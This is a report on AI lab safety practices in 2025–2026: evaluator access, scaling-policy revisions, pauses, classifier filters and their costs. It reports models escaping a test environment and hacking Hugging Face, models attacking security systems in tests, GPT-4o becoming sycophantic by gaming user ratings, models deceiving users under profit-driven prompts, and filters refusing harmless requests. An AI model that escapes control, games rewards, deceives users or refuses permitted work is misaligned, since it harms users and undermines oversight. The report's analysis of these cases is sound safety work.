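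The two leading laboratories have begun to embed outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An evaluator who is present throughout training no longer has to rely on the last week before a launch for testing, but the laboratory still decides how much to show the evaluator and whether to act on the findings.

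In 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest level in its framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also began requiring models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether they behave as their developers intend, before staff can use them (OpenAI). In a separate statement, OpenAI said that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. These are the company's own accounts, but they are evidence that safety concerns can sometimes outweigh commercial pressure. They also fit the narrower view that a laboratory will accept a delay when the danger is obvious and could reach its own systems.

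In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. Anthropic had the best overall grade, only a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI failed, although it had reported giving an outside evaluator the longest access of any company in the institute's 2025 comparison. The index covers much more than testing, so the two results don't conflict, but long access alone is a poor measure of how careful a company is.

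### Minimum testing periods

The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) commits companies that sign it to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyze tests. It says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods of evaluation. Systemic risks are those that the most capable models pose to society at large. The 20 days is an example, so a company may argue that a particular test needs less. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act (CSET).

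None of the evaluators in the table is known to have worked for 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received exactly 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it may not have had access for the whole period. The Code's 20 days also apply to a company's own testers, whose time the table doesn't show, so a short period for outside evaluators doesn't necessarily break the Code.

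The Code is stricter about reports. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The regulator should therefore not face late reports like those of 2025, but the public may still have to wait. The Code also excuses companies from outside evaluation if a model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on a set of quick tests. Test scores are a better basis for an exemption than a company's decision to call a model experimental.

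A fixed minimum period for safety testing would go further. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a laboratory register each new version of an advanced model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using it for anything but safety testing, even internally. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one that completed it, and the auditor could waive it in an emergency.

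A fixed wait would weaken the incentive to hurry, because a laboratory that skipped a test would not launch any sooner. The laboratory could still save money by skipping the test, or do little during the wait, so the rule would work best if outside evaluators had access throughout. With that access, even the ten-day version would have given the UK AI Security Institute at least six working days with Claude Opus 4.6, instead of three.

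## AI laboratories' written safety commitments

A laboratory can also make itself wait by promising not to train or release a dangerous model until it has certain safeguards. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

### What a laboratory can promise

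Most of these promises concern one of four things:

- Resources, such as a share of the company's computing power for safety research.
- A pause in training or release if a model becomes too dangerous for the existing safeguards.
- A level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters.
- Restricted release, which means that only chosen customers get the model.

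Some safety commitments have predictable costs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to meet the ASL-3 standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic expected the security part of the standard, which protects model weights from thieves who don't work for a government, to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. A promise to pause, however, costs almost nothing until the pause begins, after which the cost grows every week.

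AI companies usually judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether safeguards are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

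Suppose a laboratory loses $200 million for each week it delays a model, and its executives expect that breaking a public promise to pause would cost $1 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. Keeping the promise is cheaper than breaking it if the pause lasts less than five weeks. But the executives could instead rewrite the promise a few months earlier, before anyone has a dangerous model. If that costs $300 million in goodwill, even a two-week pause costs more than rewriting the promise. This calculation excludes the harm to outsiders that a pause would prevent, unless the executives choose to count it.

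### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

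According to Fortune's sources, even the team didn't know how to calculate the 20 percent. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, five units a year for four years, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved before 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI already had, so if its total later grew tenfold, 20 units would be 2 percent of it.

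Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it. He gave no figure for what the team had received. Leike's account is firsthand testimony that products came before safety, but it doesn't show that investors were the reason. The chips could have gone to paying customers, or to researchers trying to stay ahead of Google.

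### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards, and to stop developing any model it rated above "high". In April 2025 it changed the framework to rate models by capability and set the safeguards required at each level. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development.

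OpenAI also added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

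The clause makes some sense, because OpenAI protects few people by refusing to help with an attack on a power station if a competitor already sells a model that will help anyone do it. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions, probably while losing customers to that competitor. The promise to stay more protective also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the least careful laboratory. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although it would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed.

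Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized another part of the revision. He said the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It even promised to delete a model's weights if it had no adequate way to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, is much less demanding about future models:

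| Subject | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. | Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it had not matched them. |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would write a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. | This threshold no longer exists. |
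| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic would need security that could stop theft by governments. | Anthropic recommends that level to the whole industry. Its own plan is to research better security and monitor its AI development more closely. |
| Reports | Anthropic would publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model. | Anthropic also publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. |

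Under the new text, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several laboratories are in a close race and one of them is careless. But it wrote that such a race, though it had not yet arisen, looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic kept its existing protections. It still promises at least ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The board and the Trust must now also approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway.

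Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone. The research organization RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible".

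Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. The documented pressure therefore came from competitors. Anthropic did acknowledge in the new policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but these statements don't show that investors asked for the change.

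### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's promises were worth anything. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the critics had thought the company's commitments were already binding.

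Anthropic's old policy did allow exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic still gave the impression that its promise was binding, and failed to correct that impression.

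They were mostly negative about the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it might have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. The old thresholds created a similar incentive, because Anthropic could avoid expensive safeguards by not declaring that a model had crossed one.

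Weak but honest promises help outsiders predict what a company will do. However, Anthropic's old promise also made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and the company gave up that pressure on itself. Williams and Freund point out that it could have added promises that were easy to keep in exchange, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It must get an outside review of a report only if the model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

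A company can easily edit such a policy. Anthropic issued nine versions of its own between September 2023 and July 2026. In 2024 it admitted several small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late. The next version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said that the dangers ASL-3 addressed didn't depend much on such theft. These reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the policy easier to follow.

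Other edits made Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. By July, the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

Anthropic had also kept an important promise under the old policy when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold, but the policy required the safeguards unless it could show that the model was safely below. To comply, it had developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, which it later said it had done at a reasonable cost.

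### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, about two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, although no promise required it to hold the model back. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

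Anthropic's policy set no threshold for hacking. The 2025 version listed cyberattacks as a danger to study and mentioned restricting access to models with advanced hacking abilities or releasing them in stages. The February revision dropped that passage, but Anthropic then did roughly what the passage had described.

The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

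*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release came about two months after the April announcement, so his four months presumably include time before it.

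The restriction was costly because Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model during those months. It probably had benefits too, since large organizations got early experience with the model and describing a product as too powerful to sell is good advertising. These benefits don't show that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons, but they would have made the decision easier to defend to investors.

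### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

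OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on August 28. It did not confirm that Astra was Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), so the confirmed rating can't have caused the pause. OpenAI acted on the break-in and on a rating it could not yet rule out, which is a more cautious standard than waiting for confirmation. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning.

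OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring a model as it worked required about 20 percent as much computing power as the model itself used, a figure unrelated to the 20 percent promised in 2023. If the monitors raised a serious alarm, staff had to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

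OpenAI reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while the new model, Astra, never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, with its usual safeguards switched off. It credited the improvement to several long-running projects, so the result doesn't show how much the pause contributed.

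OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But by OpenAI's own account, the two-week pause followed the break-in. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra "as required by" the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, argued that month that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause, and that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on "market pressures". Freedman is an informed outsider, and OpenAI has not said that investors influenced the length of its pause.

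In September, OpenAI decided against releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Staff doubts and a pause that investors liked

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

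*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* describes the fears of people who have seen the models, many of whom would presumably profit from a release. It doesn't establish how many employees held each view. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

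Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

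That day's trading suggests that investors don't always punish restraint, though one day is weak evidence and other news may have affected the price. In Stein's model, companies cut what investors can't see. Investors can see a public pause, and they may think the company is avoiding a disaster or has something very powerful in reserve. They learn much less about computing power that a safety team requests but doesn't get.

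### Why some commitments held

The table compares five of these cases. The entries are judgments, especially those about commercial benefit.

| Case | Specific trigger? | Danger already visible? | Commercial benefit in restraint? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise of computing power | No | No | Little | Reportedly not kept |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, but hard to measure | Not clearly | Little | Withdrawn before Anthropic had to pause |
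| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, with doubtful cases included | Uncertain | Some | Kept |
| Restricted release of Mythos | No | Yes | Some | Carried out without a promise |
| OpenAI's slowdown on Astra | Yes, with doubtful cases included | Yes | Some | Kept for several weeks |

A specific trigger seems to help most when it covers doubtful cases. Both companies had to act if they couldn't rule out the danger, so uncertainty was a reason for caution. Uncertainty can have the opposite effect under Anthropic's newer promise to delay, which applies only if the company has clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

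Safeguards may depend more on visible danger than on the wording of commitments. Anthropic restricted Mythos without a written threshold for hacking, and OpenAI paused training after its models had broken into another company. Hacking also threatens the laboratory, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could reach its systems and weights. A promise about a danger that is still years away, like the one Superalignment was studying, has no such incident to support it.

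Outside scrutiny has a mixed record. Reporters revealed the OpenAI team's shortage of computing power only after its leaders had left, too late to help. Anthropic's critics could not stop the February revision, but readers' questions led the company to state more clearly in April that it might still pause. Scrutiny probably works better when outsiders can measure compliance while there is still time to object. OpenAI could have made that possible in 2023 by publishing the team's computing budget every quarter.

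The commitments that held also imposed only limited restrictions. Anthropic could keep selling a model once its ASL-3 filters were ready, and OpenAI's largest training run resumed within weeks. Neither case shows what a laboratory would do if it did not know how to make a model safe and every competitor kept going. Amodei allows for that possibility in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

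## Filters, refusals and other safeguards built into AI products

A laboratory can limit what a released model does by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Unlike tests done before launch, these safeguards apply to every request while the product is on sale, so the laboratory keeps paying for them.

### The cost of a thousand requests

A filter needs computing power of its own. It can slow answers down, and it sometimes refuses a harmless request. Customers who meet too many refusals may stop using the product. For 1,000 requests, the cost to the laboratory is

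1,000 × (o × g + a × m + f × (m + q × V))

Answering one request costs g in computing, and the filter adds a fraction o to that cost. Each request earns a profit of m, and customers make a fraction a fewer requests because answers are slower. The filter wrongly refuses a fraction f of requests. Each wrongful refusal has a probability q of driving the customer away, which loses the laboratory V in future profit.

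Suppose a laboratory charges 7 cents per request and spends 4 cents on computing, which leaves 3 cents of profit. It can choose between two filters. The expensive one adds 20 percent to computing costs and wrongly refuses four requests in 1,000. The cheap one adds 1 percent and wrongly refuses one in 2,000. Either would slow answers enough that customers make 1 percent fewer requests. One wrongful refusal in 100 drives away a customer worth $200 in future profit.

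| Cost per 1,000 requests | Expensive filter | Cheap filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Requests lost to delay | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Profit lost on refused requests | $0.12 | $0.02 |
| Customers who leave | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $16.42 | $1.72 |

Without a filter, the laboratory would make $30 on those requests. The expensive filter costs more than half of that, and the cheap one costs about 6 percent.

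A cheap filter is also more likely to survive when executives undervalue it. Suppose one request in 300 million would lead to a disaster costing $10 million, and either of two filters would stop it. Each filter then prevents $33 of loss per 1,000 requests, which is more than either one costs. But if executives count only a fifth of the loss, because the rest would come too late or fall on other people, they would value the benefit at $6.67 and keep the cheap filter but drop the expensive one.

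### Two generations of one filter

Anthropic has published costs for two generations of a filter it calls constitutional classifiers. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text. These classifiers sort it into what the model may and may not discuss, and their training examples are based on a list of written rules called the "constitution".

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first prototype of Anthropic's safeguard system refused about 44 percent of requests to the company's chatbot. A company could hardly sell a product that refused that many requests, and the paper concedes that the system "might not be practical to deploy". An improved version increased computing by 23.7 percent and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points.

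The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The computing figure is an estimate that assumes efficient software. This version covered only chemical weapons, and one that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of requests.

Commercial limits shaped how Sharma and colleagues set the filter's sensitivity. They first fixed ceilings on wrongful refusals, then looked for the setting that caught the most attacks within those ceilings. On one collection of ordinary conversations, for example, wrongful refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point.

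A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the older design with three newer ones:

| Design | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
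| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it takes almost no computing. It sent only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computing fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent and that protection improved.

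The same announcement reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. That comparison is misleading because the two figures come from different models and different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, its refusal rate was 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The evidence for the saving in computing is much stronger.

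In 2025, Anthropic's researchers presented the older filter's costs as low enough for practical use, but in 2026 they wrote that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Companies may be more open about a cost once they have eliminated it. This does not show that Anthropic would have dropped the older filter, since its own policy required such protection from May 2025. But it had less reason to want that policy changed once the filter cost 1 percent.

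### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it made wrongful refusals less disruptive by sending flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifying the user. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that this fallback happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

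In the cost formula, a fallback lowers q, the chance that a mistake drives the customer away. If that chance falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the laboratory in the example could use a broader filter. Wrongly flagging 40 requests per 1,000 would then cost it $8 in lost customers, the same as four refusals did before.

Anthropic made the filter so broad that at launch it caught almost all questions about biology, including many that the company knew were harmless. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

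Pressure to launch quickly therefore made this safeguard broader. A laboratory that won't release a model unprotected and doesn't want to wait can ship a crude filter and refine it later. It launches weeks sooner, but users with harmless questions get worse answers until the filter is refined.

The safeguards affected some users more than others. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every session on one account switched immediately to the substitute model, including one that contained only the word "hello" (The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). According to Silicon Canals, asking what a prion (an infectious protein) is also triggered the switch. The same article quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

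Fallback rates are also much higher per session than per request. If each request has a 0.25 percent chance of causing a fallback, a session of 20 requests has about a 5 percent chance of at least one. People who use a model for long pieces of work therefore run into the filter more often than people who ask a single question.

### The hidden downgrade

The angriest complaints concerned a restriction on people who seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop an advanced language model. The system gave them weaker help without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026) and had disclosed it in the 319-page system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the restriction "appalling".

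Anthropic apologized within days and made these fallbacks visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, was again about speed. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower, which let the company ship it quickly with few false alarms.

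The hidden safeguard was excellent by the measures in the classifier papers, because it was quick to build and rarely fired. But customers who learn that a product may secretly give them worse answers can't tell which answers to trust. The refusal rate doesn't measure this loss of trust, which extends to customers whose answers were never made worse.

### Adjustments after launch

On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers had found a way past one of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone, then restored it on July 1 with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

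Developers soon complained. *False Positives* describes fallbacks that occurred when users asked the model to look for unused code, or when their files contained words common in ordinary programs, such as "unsafe" and "hook".

The suspension shows why Anthropic accepted those complaints. Misuse of a model mostly harms people outside the company, but when a government can respond by stopping sales within days, the company quickly loses revenue too. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, since weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but it still tightened the filter.

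On August 7 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's own tests, this cut biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to another model instead of Fable 5, by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help with questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but professional research in fields such as virology still went to another model. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no rate, so outsiders could not tell whether any protection had been lost.

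In September, Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 beside those for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only approved organizations could use. The comparison gave an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because cybersecurity filters affected tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Publishing the gap lets customers judge how much performance they lose, but it also gives anyone who wants a weaker filter a number to cite, and there is no comparable number for the attacks the filter prevents.

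Customers carry some costs that don't appear in a benchmark:

- Businesses that build products on Fable 5 have to plan for refusals, fallbacks and new billing rules, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.
- Customers pay for some requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says it charges for these in the categories with the fewest false alarms, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.
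- Anthropic keeps users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Some outside evaluators therefore withheld their private test questions, and others couldn't finish their tests because the filter blocked or rerouted them (*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*).

In the last case, one safeguard got in the way of another.

Anthropic kept the filters in place when it released Fable 5.2 on November 9. By then it had also expanded the programs through which cybersecurity and life-science organizations could apply for the less restricted version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such exemptions probably help a filter last, because they satisfy the people with the best reason to campaign against it. They also require Anthropic to check applicants well, which is another burden.

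### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Numbers can also defeat a safeguard that consists of someone's judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model whose original safety evaluations it had squeezed into a week the year before. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of how this version reached the public. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

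OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them in several ways and adjusting the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main score that had been keeping flattery in check.

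OpenAI then reviewed the update in four ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior looked good, but none of those that decided a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they looked mostly for help the model might give to malicious users.
- Experienced staff talked with the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
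- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts felt uneasy about it. The company released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

The GPT‑4o update reached users on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

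The A/B test judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Flattery would help a model do well on such a test, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. In the terms of the multitask model, users' approval was the measured task and honesty was the unmeasured one.

The expert testers had noticed something the numbers didn't show, but their warning is easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about every update, ignoring them once was less careless than it looks. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention a deadline or pressure from investors, so the case shows how favorable numbers can outweigh testers' doubts, but not why the company didn't wait a few days to investigate.

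In response, OpenAI committed to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is human judgment and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The first of these rules matters most. Before it, uneasy testers had to persuade colleagues who had good results, much as ethics staff have to prove that a product will do harm. Now the testers' unease can be enough reason to stop. But somebody still has to decide whether a doubt is serious enough, and that person will know what a delay costs and have only an impression to weigh against it.

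### Instructions from a business customer

Many people use AI through a business other than the laboratory that built it, such as a shop or a travel agency. That business can also weaken the model's safeguards, because it gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested what happens when those instructions favor sales over the user's safety.

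The study used 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the model was the assistant for a business whose most profitable products were the most likely to harm the user. The system prompt stated the profit on each product. Each scenario had five versions, ranging from one with a neutral assistant to one that told the assistant that "Revenue is the only metric" and ordered it to leave out warnings that might put off a buyer.

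One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user over several turns of conversation. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the assistant from 1, meaning that it protected the user, to 10, meaning that it fully obeyed the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. They report these rates for the most extreme instructions:

| Model | Catastrophic failures, all scenarios | Health scenarios only |
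|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

In one conversation, a user taking blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe. Grok 4.1 falsely answered that there were no known interactions and discouraged the user from consulting a doctor. The eight models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater, and five did significantly worse in the scenarios where it was most severe.

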